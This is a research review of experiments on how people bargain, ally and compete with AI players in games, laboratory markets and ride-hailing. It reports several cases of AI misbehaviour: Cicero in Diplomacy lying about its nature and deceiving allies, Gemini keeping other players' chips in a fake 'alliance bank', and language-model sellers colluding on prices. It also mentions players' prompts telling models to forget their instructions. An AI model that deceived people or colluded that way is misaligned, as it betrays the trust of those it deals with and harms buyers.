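Earlier work gave good reason to expect a difference. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis found that people showed more concern for a machine's earnings when they knew a human would receive them. In another two-player experiment, *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike but were more willing to give up money when a human benefited from the algorithm's earnings.

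In the three-player game, describing an AI player as a delegate rather than an autonomous agent made little difference to its earnings. Players labelled human earned £0.160 more per round than those labelled autonomous agents and £0.148 more than those labelled delegates. Players labelled delegates still earned about 17% less than those labelled human.

This doesn't prove that the two descriptions are equivalent. The 95% interval for the change in the gap runs from a reduction of £0.084 to an increase of £0.069, so being a delegate could have cut the penalty by about half. The researchers also ran an equivalence test, which treated differences smaller than 0.2 standard deviations, or £0.071 a round, as too small to matter. To pass, the 90% interval had to fall entirely between −£0.071 and £0.071. It ran from −£0.072 to £0.057, so it missed by £0.001 (p = 0.051). The researchers based the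 limit on the variation between participants. If they had used the variation between individual rounds, the limit would have been £0.118 and the test would have passed easily (p = 0.002).

Opening offers faintly suggest that delegates did slightly better than autonomous AIs. Among proposers labelled human, the premium for human opponents was 0.93 points when the AI was autonomous and 0.68 when it was a delegate. Among proposers labelled AI, it was about 0.6 in both cases. Godazgar and colleagues reported these averages without testing the difference.

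Other studies have also found that people earn less when an AI decides for them. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which ChatGPT made decisions for a participant, who received the resulting money. In the ultimatum game, where a responder can only accept or reject a proposed split, people offered about 6% less when ChatGPT would respond for the participant. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell from 56% to 49%. Giving ChatGPT the participant's answers to seven personality questions, so that it could decide as they might, didn't restore the lost earnings.

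People may also hold a delegate to a stricter standard. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked participants in Britain and the United States to rate how socially appropriate various decisions were. They paid participants for matching the most common answer, so the ratings measure what people think others approve of. Participants rated an offer as less appropriate when a language model made it on someone's behalf than when the person made it, and they considered it more acceptable to reject the model's offer. These ratings concern offers made by a machine, so they can't directly explain why a machine receives less. They do suggest that an agent acting for a person doesn't have the same standing as that person.

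These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Von Schenk and colleagues compared machines with a human beneficiary to machines without one, while Dvorak and colleagues compared a delegate to a person deciding for themselves. A machine could do better with a beneficiary than without one and still do worse than a human. Godazgar and colleagues made both comparisons in one game and found a clear penalty for delegates but no clear benefit from having a principal.

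### Dropouts, doubts and a single country

About 31% of the people who joined a group are missing from the final sample. Most of them timed out, failed a quiz on the rules or left early. Another 233 left before finishing all ten rounds, including 149 who had to stop because someone else in their group had quit. The published counts aren't broken down by label. Players didn't know their own label, so it couldn't have made them quit, but some may have quit because of poor offers, which players labelled AI received more often. If so, the groups with the worst treatment would be missing from the data, and the true penalty would be larger than the reported one.

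The deception mostly worked, as only 9.2% of participants said, when asked at the end, that they had doubted the AI players were real AI systems. If those people treated all players alike, the penalty among believers would be about £0.165 a round instead of £0.150. This correction is rough because the question may have missed some doubters and prompted doubt in other participants.

A bigger concern is that the experiment drew so much attention to the labels. Participants had to identify their opponents' labels before and after playing, and the researchers dropped those who failed the second check. This ensured that the remaining participants knew which opponents were labelled AI, but it may have suggested that the labels ought to affect their choices. In the gender experiment, where silhouettes were shown without comment, about 70% of participants said they hadn't noticed them. A small notice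 that one negotiator is an AI might have less effect than a label people have to memorise.

All the participants came from one online panel in the United States. The 18% figure may not hold elsewhere, since the Trust game produced very different results in the United States and Japan. It also may not hold for every age group, since proposers under 30 offered human opponents 0.86 points more than AI opponents, while the gap was 0.47 points among those aged 50 or over.

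## Multiplayer strategy games: who gets attacked and why

All three players in the 12-point game had equal power. In many strategy games, some players are stronger than others, and the weaker ones often combine against the strongest, even when all the players are human.

### Why the strongest player gets left out

In 1957 the psychologists Vinacke and Arkoff had groups of three people race around a board for a prize of 100 points. *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978) describes the rules and reproduces the results. Each player had a weight, and at every roll of the die all three moved at once, each by the number rolled times their weight. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the strongest player was certain to win if everybody played alone. But any two players could ally at any point by agreeing how to split the prize. They then combined their positions and weights for the rest of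 the game. Since 3 + 2 is more than 4, any pair could beat the third player.

The two weakest players formed an alliance in 59 of the 90 games. The strongest player joined an alliance in 29, and two games had none. Of the 88 alliances, 67% left out the strongest player, twice the one-third expected by chance. Alliances were rarer when the strongest player had a bigger advantage. With weights of 3, 1 and 1, the weaker players couldn't catch the strongest even together, and 62 of 90 games ended without an alliance.

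Vinacke and Arkoff tested a theory by the sociologist Theodore Caplow, who assumed that people want to control others and that the stronger partner in a pair controls the weaker. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the middle player would control the weakest but submit to the strongest, and would therefore want the weakest as a partner. The weakest would be the junior partner either way. Caplow therefore predicted that the weakest player would join one of the other two, but his assumptions did not determine which. In the experiment, the weakest player joined the middle one almost three times as often as it joined the strongest (59 games against 20).

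A later theory by William Gamson offers a reason. Gamson assumed that people expect a share of the prize in proportion to what they bring to an alliance. The weakest player would then expect 2/6 of the prize, or 33 points, from allying with the strongest, but 2/5, or 40 points, from allying with the middle player. The middle player would expect 43 points with the strongest and 60 with the weakest, so the weakest and middle players would each expect more from allying with each other.

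The race gave the weaker players another motive, because they would lose if they did nothing. *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation* (Wissink, van Beest and colleagues, 2021) removed that motive by using a game in which three landowners held 4, 3 and 2 acres and a developer would pay €100,000 for five or more acres. Any two landowners could sell together but none could sell alone, so the extra acres brought no real advantage. The two smaller landowners still made the deal in 67% of 52 groups of students and in 65% of 80 groups recruited online.

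The opening offers show how this happened. The largest landowners asked for about 60% of the money, more than anyone else. The others seem to have expected this. Among the students, 55 of the 61 smallest landowners made their first offer to the middle one, before seeing what anybody would ask for. But the largest landowner was often included after asking for less. In the two experiments together, the largest landowner was in the deal in 20 of the 32 groups where their opening offer claimed less than the middle landowner's, and in only 17 of the 72 where it claimed more.

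The effect isn't universal. Kline noted that some earlier studies of such groups found all three pairs equally common, and argued that extraneous factors, such as differences in status, could explain the conflicting results. Some evidence also comes from games in which players attack each other instead of sharing a prize. *Development and Test of a Model of Conflict in a Truel* (Hartman, 1970) found that the two weaker players in a three-player game "quite consistently" attacked the strongest opponent available to them. The strongest player's choice of target depended on how power was distributed.

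### What this predicts for a strong AI

People who believe an AI is the best player in their group may team up against it because they think they will lose to it otherwise, as in the race. Or they may approach each other first because they expect it to drive a hard bargain, as the smaller landowners did. They would treat a human champion the same way for the same reasons.

Both reasons depend on what people believe about the machine, and those beliefs may be wrong. The students in Barak and Costa-Gomes's guessing game expected language models to reason much further than they did. Players could therefore form a coalition against a mediocre machine because they think it is formidable, and many might want to partner with a strong one they underestimate.

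The effect of strength could also be larger than the effect of the label. In the race, the strongest player was left out of 67% of two-player alliances. In the experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, a lone player labelled AI was left out of about 46% of two-player deals. But the games are too different for a precise comparison.

The analogy between weight and skill is imperfect. Skill is harder to observe than the weights in the race, which everybody could see. An ally's weight also counted in full towards a joint victory. A skilful ally is useful too, but if alliances aren't binding, it is also better able to betray its partner later. Strength might therefore make a machine an attractive ally early in a game and a dangerous one near the end.

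### Diplomacy with a hidden machine

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power, and whoever holds 18 of the 34 "supply centres" on the map wins. The players write their orders separately and reveal them at the same time. Units can support those of another player, so allies are valuable, but players don't have to keep their promises. Players commonly gang up on the leader, and games between experienced players often end in a draw because the others coordinate to stop anyone from reaching 18.

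Researchers at Meta introduced an agent called Diplodocus for a version of Diplomacy without messages, in which players can signal only through their moves. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had six humans and one AI agent. Everyone was anonymous, and the players knew that an agent was present but not which power it controlled. Two versions of Diplodocus played 50 games each and averaged 27% and 26% of the available score, compared with an equal share of 14%. Both averages were higher than those of every human who played more than two games.

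The researchers kept the players anonymous partly because they feared that humans would try "to collectively eliminate the agents". They called targeting the agent "a simple way to break the symmetry". The seven powers start the game fairly evenly balanced, and each player has little basis for choosing whom to attack. If six people know which power is the machine, they have an obvious common target, even if none of them dislikes machines and they can't communicate.

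The tournament prevented anyone from finding out whether that worry was justified. It shows that a machine can do well when its opponents can't identify it.

The researchers also asked three experts to review games by four agents. The experts knew they were judging machines but not which agent was which, and their preferences depended on how each one played. All three would have chosen a version of Diplodocus as a partner. One said they would also love to have DORA, the weakest agent, in a game because it would improve their own chances of winning outright. This is only an opinion about hypothetical games, but it fits the prediction that people may welcome a weak machine, if only to take advantage of it.

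### How Cicero passed as human

Meta's other agent, Cicero, played the full game, in which players negotiate in private messages. According to Meta, it played 40 games against 82 anonymous people in an online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was more than double theirs, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

Cicero's opponents knew even less than Diplodocus's did. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta didn't tell them beforehand that a machine was playing, and only asked afterwards whether they thought any opponent had been a computer. Gizmodo reported that Meta's researchers saw no messages during the games suggesting that anyone suspected an AI. Players can't form a coalition against an opponent for being a machine if they don't know it is one, though they can still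 attack it for other reasons.

Cicero sometimes made false statements that hid the fact that it was an AI. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which Cicero's servers went down for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, Cicero replied that it was on the phone with a girlfriend. Meta had aimed to make Cicero "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked to.

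In another of their examples, Cicero joined a coalition against a human. Playing France, it agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone moved there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack.

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, describes a less obvious form of deception in Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), *AI Finds A Way*. Cicero generated several possible messages that matched its plans, and a filter removed any that would weaken its position. If Cicero planned to attack the person it was writing to, the filter removed every honest message, so Cicero sent nothing. On the next turn it often apologised for not having seen the other player's message in time. People tended to accept this and keep working with it, at least the first time.

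The excuse is believable from a busy person with six opponents to answer, but a player who knew that Cicero was a program would have had much less reason to accept it. Some of Cicero's success may therefore have depended on people not knowing it was a program.

### When players knew to look for Cicero

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 further games and told the players in advance that a computer was taking part. Each game had two to four humans, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. The researchers asked the players to guess which powers were machines, and scored the guesses with a measure that reaches 1 when a player finds every machine and mislabels no humans. The average was 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 by the end. So late in a game, most copies of Cicero were close to being known as machines.

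Copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats and won 20 of the 24 games. They would have won about 14 if all players had been equally good. People had little chance to organise a coalition, because they usually made up less than half of the players and first had to work out who the other humans were. The researchers didn't measure whether humans allied with each other more than with Cicero.

When asked to mark their own lies, people marked 273 messages to Cicero and 45 to other humans. The published rates, 3.7% and 0.6%, divide both numbers by all the messages people sent, but more than twice as many went to Cicero as to other humans. Dividing by the messages sent to each kind of recipient gives about 5.3% and 2.0%, so people lied to Cicero between two and three times as often as to each other, not six times as often, as the published rates imply.

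Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied more to Cicero because they believed it wouldn't hold a grudge. They may also have lied because it was strong, since misleading the likely winner makes sense whether that player is a human or an AI. People broke promises to Cicero no more often than to humans, in 1.2% of their messages to it and 1.5% of those to humans, though only about half of the broken promises that the researchers' software flagged were real.

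People were also warier of Cicero. They suspected a lie in 14.4% of its messages, compared with 7.1% of messages from humans, although by the software's count Cicero broke its commitments to people about half as often as they broke theirs to each other. When someone suggested a move that a person hadn't already planned, the person adopted it 10.9% of the time if it came from Cicero and 21.1% of the time if it came from a human. Part of that gap may come from how Cicero wrote, because the researchers never tested the same messages under a human label. The study shows less cooperation with a machine that people had mostly identified, but not a coalition against it.

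### One person against three machines

*We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (early 2026) reports on a project that put So Long Sucker online, a four-player game that John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950. Players lay coloured chips on piles, capture piles from each other and drop out when they run out of chips. Temporary alliances help, but only one player can win. Each visitor played against three language models, such as Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, and knew that they were machines. Humans won 535 of 605 completed games, or 88.4%, compared with the 25% expected if all four players were equal.

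With only one human playing, no human coalition could form. The results show that individual people could beat these models, but stronger models have come out since.

Even the 88.4% may be too high, because people finished only about a tenth of the sessions they started. The project argues that they weren't quitting to avoid defeat, since 98% of those who left after at least one turn did so before anyone was eliminated. But a player can be losing badly long before the first elimination. Of the 1,117 sessions that reached turn 20, 605 finished. If everyone who left after turn 20 would have lost, the human win rate would fall to 535 out of 1,117, or 48%, still nearly twice the chance rate. If everyone who left after even one turn would have lost, it would fall to 15%. Neither assumption is realistic. Many people probably got bored or found that the AI had stalled, as the project suggests, and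 the win rate was similar in short and long games. The human advantage is likely real, but its size is uncertain.

The project also concludes that AI deception works on other AIs but not on people, though its games don't establish the second part. In games among AIs, Gemini 3 Flash won 70% of the longest matches, sometimes by offering to keep other players' chips in an "alliance bank" and then refusing to return them. Against humans it won only 3.7%, but humans won 88.4% of those games, which left an average of about 3.9% for each of the three AI seats. Gemini therefore did about as well as the average AI opponent. The "alliance bank" also came up only seven times in 607 games with people, too rarely to show that humans saw through it.

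When an AI captured a pile, it targeted another AI 86% of the time. If it chose evenly among its opponents, the rate would be 67% while all four players survive, because each AI faces two AIs and one human, and 50% after one AI drops out. The models targeted each other more often than chance would predict, though the figure may partly reflect whose chips were in the piles.

This is the reverse of what Vinacke and Arkoff saw. The human was usually the strongest player, and the three weaker players could have combined to stop them. The weaker players mentioned the human 92% of the time in their private reasoning, yet they mostly captured from each other. The project describes the human strategy as divide and conquer, but the human players may not have needed to divide their opponents.

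In 12 games, a few people typed messages telling their language model opponents to forget their instructions and obey the player. None of the models complied. The humans still won all 12 games, which would happen about 23% of the time at their usual win rate.

The project reports that humans "disproportionately" targeted Kimi K2, which accounted for 51.1% of their captures, compared with 3.9% for Qwen3. It concludes that being ignored is the best strategy, since Qwen3 also had the highest win rate among the AIs, at 9.4%. The capture figures are not adjusted for how often each model played. In the games that the project lists by team, Kimi K2 held about 55% of the AI seats and Qwen3 about 6%. In 207 of those games, all three of the human's opponents were Kimi K2. Humans captured from Kimi K2 slightly less often than its share of seats would predict, and from Qwen3 perhaps a third less often.

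The evidence on Qwen3 is also limited, since it won 9.4% of about 95 listed games, or roughly nine. The claim that mixed teams of models are the hardest to beat has even less support. The mixed team with the best record won two of only five games, and the runner-up was three copies of the same model.

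## Laboratory markets with human and algorithmic sellers or traders

In the 12-point game and in So Long Sucker, one player's gain is another's loss. But sellers in a market can all earn more through tacit collusion, which keeps prices high at the buyers' expense. Human sellers who face an algorithm could therefore form a coalition against it, or with it against the buyers.

### Three sellers and two prices

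*Human-Algorithm Interaction* (Normann and Sternberg, 2021) set up a market of this kind with 309 participants in Düsseldorf and Bonn. In every round, three sellers each choose a price of 100 or 60. Twenty-four simulated customers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller, and sellers who tie for the lowest price split the customers equally. Production costs nothing, so a seller's profit is the price times the units sold.

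| Own price | Both rivals price high | One high, one low | Both price low |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (100) | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| Low (60) | 1,440 | 720 | 480 |

A seller earns more in that round by setting a low price, whatever the rivals do. But if all three sellers set a low price, each gets 480 instead of 800.

The experiment had four conditions. In two, people ran all three firms. In the other two, an algorithm set one firm's price on behalf of a participant, who made no decisions but received that firm's profit. Within each pair of conditions, the researchers told one group of participants whether an algorithm was present and told the other only that there was a 50% chance of one. Everyone played three games of 20 to 24 rounds, with new rivals in each game and no way to send messages.

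The algorithm followed a rule called proportional tit-for-tat. It starts with the high price, and if j of its n − 1 rivals priced high in the previous round, it prices high with probability j/(n − 1). With two rivals, it always prices high if both did, does so half the time if one did, and never does if neither did. The participants didn't know the rule but could learn it by playing.

### What two humans could gain by working together

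The two humans can take turns, with one pricing low and the other high in each round. One of the algorithm's two rivals will then always have priced high in the previous round, so the algorithm prices high half the time. When the algorithm prices high, the human pricing low serves every customer and earns 1,440. When it prices low, it and that human earn 720 each. The human pricing low therefore earns an average of (1,440 + 720)/2 = 1,080 and the other human earns nothing, so each human averages 540 over two rounds. The algorithm averages (0 + 720)/2 = 360.

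This is more than the 480 that each seller earns when all three price low, and the algorithm earns a third less than either human. But it is well below the 800 that each seller would earn if all three priced high. The two humans can never earn more than 1,600 between them in a round, and they earn that much only when all three sellers price high.

Undercutting the algorithm together works even less well. If both humans price low while it prices high, they earn 720 each. The algorithm then prices low in the next round. To bring back its high price, both humans have to price high in that round, while it takes all the customers and earns 1,440. Over the two rounds, the humans average 360 each and the algorithm averages 720.

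In the 12-point game, two people can exclude the machine and divide its share, but in this market the humans gain more from the machine's cooperation than from anything they can take from it.

Turn-taking is also hard to keep up without talking. The human whose turn it is to price high earns nothing in that round but could expect 600 by pricing low.

### What the participants did

The table shows how often sellers chose the high price in rounds 6 to 19, excluding the unsettled start and end of each game.

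| Sellers | What participants knew | First game | Third game | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | No algorithm | 23.3% | 27.7% | 26.2% |
| Three humans | 50% chance of one | 12.3% | 21.8% | 18.7% |
| Two humans, one algorithm | Algorithm present | 16.2% | 38.1% | 28.2% |
| Two humans, one algorithm | 50% chance of one | 11.1% | 50.6% | 33.7% |

When the two kinds of information are pooled, markets with an algorithm had significantly higher prices from the second game on. The figures for the humans alone are almost the same, so the algorithm's own choices don't explain the higher prices.

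One reason may be that a seller who prices high gains only if both rivals also price high. If each human rival is equally likely to price high or to undercut, the chance that both price high is one in four. When one rival is a program that always starts with a high price, the chance is one in two. Normann and Sternberg calculate that sellers with these beliefs should risk pricing high if the chance of another round is at least 89% in a market of three humans, or at least 81% when the program replaces one of them.

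The result is weaker when people know a machine is participating. When people knew for certain whether an algorithm was present, the difference between the two kinds of market was not statistically significant. Knowing about the algorithm also did not significantly change how often sellers priced high. In the third game, sellers priced high 12.5 percentage points less often when they knew about the algorithm than when they were unsure, which could be a machine penalty or chance. With only four sessions per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate penalty.

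People seemed to blame machines for low prices. At the end of the experiment, Normann and Sternberg paid participants who had been unsure whether their market included an algorithm to estimate the chance that it did. The average estimate was 46% in markets with an algorithm and 58% in markets without one. People may therefore mistake a human who keeps undercutting others for a machine, and a cooperative machine for a human.

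### Why the algorithm's owner earned less

Across the three games, participants who owned an algorithm earned less than their human rivals. The difference was statistically significant but very small. In the regression, it was 139 points over the 14 rounds, or about 10 points a round, which is roughly 2% of earnings and worth 14 cents. If the humans had constantly taken turns, the gap would have been 180 points a round.

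Human sellers can earn more than the algorithm without planning to. After a round in which one rival had priced high and the other low, the algorithm priced high half the time, while people did so only 26% of the time. A seller who prices high while somebody else prices low sells nothing, so the algorithm's rule left it without sales more often. A human who followed the same rule would presumably have lost money too, but the experiment did not test this.

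The pattern of prices is also evidence against turn-taking. If two humans took turns, every round would contain both a high and a low price. Normann and Sternberg found that such mixed rounds were rare in the third game, because sellers soon settled on either all pricing high or all pricing low. The study therefore shows unequal earnings, but no human coalition against the algorithm.

The coalitions that did form included the algorithm and left out the buyers. Each customer was willing to pay up to 100, so at a price of 60 the 24 customers together saved 24 × 40 = 960. At a price of 100 they saved nothing, and the sellers' combined profit rose by the same amount, from 1,440 to 2,400. Reciprocity between sellers, whether human or machine, can hurt people who take no part in it. Normann and Sternberg note that authorities in the United States and Britain have punished sellers who explicitly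 agreed to coordinate their prices through algorithms.

### A program that one person can exploit

In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Werner (2025) varied the number of algorithms in a market and told all participants which sellers used one. Two or three sellers chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated customers bought from the cheapest seller if the price was 4 or less. As in the earlier experiment, a passive participant received each algorithm's profit.

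The algorithm had learned its strategy in advance by playing against other algorithms in simulations. It prices at 4 if every seller charged 4 in the previous round, or if every seller charged 1. It prices at 1 after almost any other combination. Game theorists call this kind of strategy "win-stay, lose-shift".

| Sellers | Average market price |
|---|---|
| Two humans | 2.48 |
| One human, one algorithm | 2.61 |
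| Two algorithms | 3.97 |
| Three humans | 1.86 |
| Two humans, one algorithm | 1.32 |
| One human, two algorithms | 2.48 |
| Three algorithms | 2.26 |

A human who understands the rule can charge 3 when the algorithm charges 4 and take every customer. If the human then matches the algorithm's price of 1, the algorithm goes back to 4 and the human can undercut it again.

This earns the human more than keeping to a price of 4 when there are two algorithms, but less when there is only one. Against one algorithm, the human earns 180 and then 30, an average of 105 a round, compared with 120 from keeping to 4. Against two, the human earns 180 and then 20, an average of 100, compared with 80 from a three-way split at that price.

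Werner estimated which strategies people were using by the last game. About 29% exploited the algorithms, both in markets with one algorithm and in markets with two, although doing so was profitable only with two. Cooperation was more common, at about 61% with one algorithm and 48% with two. These estimates are rough, with standard errors of around 10 percentage points.

In markets with two humans and one algorithm, the humans have to coordinate to exploit the algorithm. Both must charge 1 in the same round to make it return to a price of 4. If both then charge 3, they earn 90 each and the algorithm earns nothing. In the next round, all three charge 1 and earn 20 each. Over these two rounds, each human averages 55 per round and the algorithm averages 10, whereas each seller would earn 80 per round if all three charged 4.

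Most human pairs managed neither. Prices stayed close to 1, where each seller earns about 20. Werner attributes this to the humans' failure to coordinate. Adding a second human made the algorithm harder to exploit, but this hardly benefited its owner, because the algorithm was also stuck at the low price.

People may still feel differently about machines when they are in a group. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on groups of humans and machines, cites evidence that small groups are more likely than individuals to compete with robots and bully them. In Werner's market, the sellers couldn't talk to each other, so they had no easy way to turn any such feelings into a joint plan.

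Werner found that adding one algorithm to a market with two humans lowered prices compared with an all-human market, the opposite of what Normann and Sternberg found. The evidence is fairly weak (p = 0.07), with only seven independent groups in each condition. A difference between the two programs could also explain the contrast. Normann and Sternberg's program, proportional tit-for-tat, prices high half the time when only one of its two rivals does, which rewards a single person for trying to raise prices. Werner's, win-stay, lose-shift, keeps its price at 1 until all the sellers' prices match, so one person who experiments with a price of 2 can keep the market price from rising.

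### When people choose whether to delegate

In both experiments, the researchers decided who would have an algorithm. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) let some participants choose. They had 300 people play five games in two-seller markets with the same prices, customers and algorithm as Werner's. A third always set their own prices, a third could hand a whole game over to the algorithm, and the rest could ask for its recommendations but didn't have to follow them.

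If both sellers delegated, they would charge 4 in every round and earn 120 each. In the first game, the option to delegate raised the average market price to 3.16, compared with 2.52 without it. By the last game, however, the average price was 2.72 when people could delegate, 2.22 when they could get recommendations and 3.12 when no algorithm was available.

This was partly because many people who set their own prices exploited opponents who had delegated. Nobody told them whether the opponent was using the algorithm, but they had practised against it and could often recognise it. After each game, people whose opponent had delegated estimated the chance that the opponent had done so at 81% on average. In 34.6% of the 127 mixed markets, the human repeatedly undercut the algorithm and then set a price of 1 to reset it. People whose algorithm was exploited this way earned 21 points a round,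 compared with 90 for those who delegated in the other mixed markets.

The humans who did this also gave up money, since they could expect 105 points a round instead of 120, as the calculation for Werner's two-seller market shows. Normann and colleagues conclude that these participants wanted to outperform their opponent. Few people gave up money to get ahead of a machine in the Stag Hunt experiment of Karpus and colleagues, but there a 50-point lead cost 50 points. Here a 90-point lead (105 against 15) cost only 15, so even a mild desire to win could be enough to make people accept the loss.

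Poor judgement is another possible explanation. Normann and colleagues cite an experiment by Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a robot whose strategy they knew. The players had no human opponent to beat, but they still defected more often than was good for them. If people in the pricing experiment did want to win, their rival may have been the person who had delegated to the algorithm. That experiment didn't include a human who played by the algorithm's rule, so it can't show whether the machine itself provoked the behaviour.

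In each of these markets, only one human made decisions against the algorithm, so the study shows individuals exploiting it, not a coalition. The principal bore the loss, having committed to the algorithm for the whole game with no way to intervene.

Even so, people who delegated earned more on average. Against an opponent who had also delegated, they earned 120 points a round, compared with 95 for those who set prices by hand. Against an opponent who set their own prices, the figures were 57 and 50. Participants chose whether to delegate, so these differences may partly reflect who chose to do so. But in the first game, 59% of those who delegated and faced a human earned less than the average for two humans playing each other. Fewer people delegated as the games went on.

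Exploitation can't explain the low prices among people who only received recommendations. Many of them asked for the algorithm's advice and then overrode it, often by charging less than the recommended 4. This led the algorithm to recommend 1, and when they didn't follow that advice either, the return to 4 took longer. The low prices benefited buyers, whatever the sellers' motives.

### Traders who expect an algorithm

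People might also change their behaviour merely because they think a machine is present. Farjam and Kirchkamp (2015) tested this in *Bubbles in Hybrid Markets*, using a market where six anonymous traders bought and sold an asset for 15 rounds. The asset paid a random dividend averaging 24 points each round, so it was worth 15 × 24 = 360 points at the start and 24 points less after every round. Traders had a printed table of these values, but prices in experiments like this usually climb far above them and then crash.

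Farjam and Kirchkamp told some groups that all the traders were human, and others that one might be an algorithm. In the main comparison, all the traders in both sets of groups were in fact human. Everyone had also seen the same word cloud about how algorithms trade, which the researchers had made from earlier participants' descriptions. The groups therefore differed only in whether people thought they might be trading with an algorithm.

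Overpricing was clearly smaller when traders expected that an algorithm might be present. The researchers estimated odds of 20,000 to 1 that this expectation reduced overpricing, although they ran only 12 markets in each condition and all the traders were men. Prices also seemed to fluctuate less (odds of about 7 to 1) and trades seemed to happen faster (about 3 to 1), but the evidence for these effects was much weaker.

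Farjam and Kirchkamp can only speculate about the cause. People may have expected an algorithm to trade more rationally, and so had less hope of selling at an inflated price, or they may have found the market less exciting. The study shows that people priced more cautiously, but they couldn't tell who was on the other side of a deal, so they had no way to avoid an algorithm, combine against it or give it worse terms.

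The effect may not be robust. Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2023) found that announcing the possible presence of robots did not change how accurately people priced assets. The University of Melbourne's *Human-robot interaction in financial markets* describes an experiment in which participants could turn trading robots on and off while also trading by hand. Bubbles were as large and frequent as when everybody traded by hand, and the early periods also had sudden crashes and price surges that didn't occur in manual trading.

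### Language-model sellers

The algorithms in these pricing experiments follow fixed rules that can be stated in a sentence or two. Sellers built on language models are less predictable, but researchers have mostly tested them against other programs. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that such agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being instructed to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions substantially affected how high the prices went.

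How a firm sets up the model also matters. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), agents competed in markets where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that chose a price each round after seeing the full history, including their rivals' prices, could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Prices moved towards cost when agents saw only a summary of past results and updated their pricing plan every 25 or 50 rounds. In some markets that mixed setups, one agent held a high price while the other regularly undercut it, much as people undercut the algorithm in the experiment by Normann and colleagues.

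Mixing different kinds of seller often makes it harder to keep prices high. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that pairing a patient language-model agent with a short-sighted one left prices only about 10% above the competitive level. Pairing language-model agents with the simpler kind of learning algorithm that Werner used prevented lasting coordination. None of these simulations included a human seller, who would be yet another kind of rival.

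In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), each participant designs a pricing algorithm, in some cases with advice from a chatbot, and the algorithm then competes with another participant's for 50 rounds. Because participants only design the algorithms, the study does not show how human sellers would set their own prices against a competitor they know is a language model.

The closest evidence comes from a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with two players and no market, that Anwar and Georgalos ran with GPT-5.2. Cooperation with the model started strongly and then levelled off, while pairs of humans went on to cooperate almost completely. Chatting before every round, which greatly increases cooperation between humans, had no detectable effect on cooperation with the model.

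If that also holds in markets, letting sellers talk could change the results for groups with two humans and a machine. Werner's human sellers failed to coordinate when they could only watch each other's prices, and Werner cites experimental evidence that communication makes collusion among humans much easier. Two people who could message each other might agree to undercut the algorithm together, or to include it, with all three charging the highest price buyers will pay. In Werner's market, the second plan would earn each person 80 points a round instead of 55, but it works only if they trust the machine to keep its price high.

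## Drivers and customers acting together against an algorithm

Ride-hailing drivers can talk to each other, unlike the human sellers in Werner's market. They also know that fares go up when few drivers are available, which is the rule they want to exploit.

In 2019, ABC News reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, were turning off their apps at the same time several times a night. The pricing system detected a shortage and raised the fare. After a minute or two, the drivers logged back in and took trips at the higher price. *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (Yu, Ma and Wierman, 2022) cites this report and several similar cases. In 2015, users of a London drivers' forum urged each other to stay logged off until fares surged. A year later, a driver in Los Angeles suggested that drivers take turns at the airport entrance with a sign telling others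 to wait for 2.5 times the normal fare. Many DoorDash couriers refused every order until the company raised the pay for it to at least $7.

The airport drivers and the couriers formed coalitions. The forum posts openly propose a joint plan, though they don't show how many drivers followed it. In each case, the aim was to exploit the system together rather than exclude it, because the drivers wanted a better offer from it.

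### How a log-off works

Yu and colleagues model one busy area, such as a city centre when the bars close, where drivers and riders arrive at steady rates. The platform tries to maximise the total benefit to both, minus the cost of their waiting time. It adjusts the fare gradually according to how many drivers are online, and ignores nearby drivers who have the app off.

The drivers' strategy uses two fare thresholds. They all log off when the fare falls to the lower one and log back in when it climbs to the upper one. Once they have agreed on the thresholds, they don't need to communicate again, because the app shows everyone the current fare.

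In the main example, one driver and five riders arrive per unit of time. The most that a rider will pay, beyond the driver's basic costs, is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1, so 5(1 − p) riders per unit of time want a trip at a fare of p. At a fare of 0.8, one rider wants a trip for each driver who arrives, and the platform tries to keep the fare at that level.

Suppose the drivers log off when the fare falls to 0.3 and return when it reaches 0.9. The fare moves by 0.1 per unit of time, so they spend six units offline and six online. Twelve drivers arrive over the cycle, and all of them have to find riders during the six units online. When they return, the platform detects many drivers and starts cutting the fare. Demand averages two riders per unit of time as the fare falls, which is just enough for the 12 drivers, but most of those riders travel when the fare is low. Only about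 one trip in 16 pays more than 0.8, and the average fare is 0.525.

The table shows the benefit to each side per unit of time, after subtracting waiting costs. In the second example, fares rise twice as fast as they fall, and drivers' time is worth more.

| | Example 1, steady fare | Example 1, log-offs | Example 2, steady fare | Example 2, log-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
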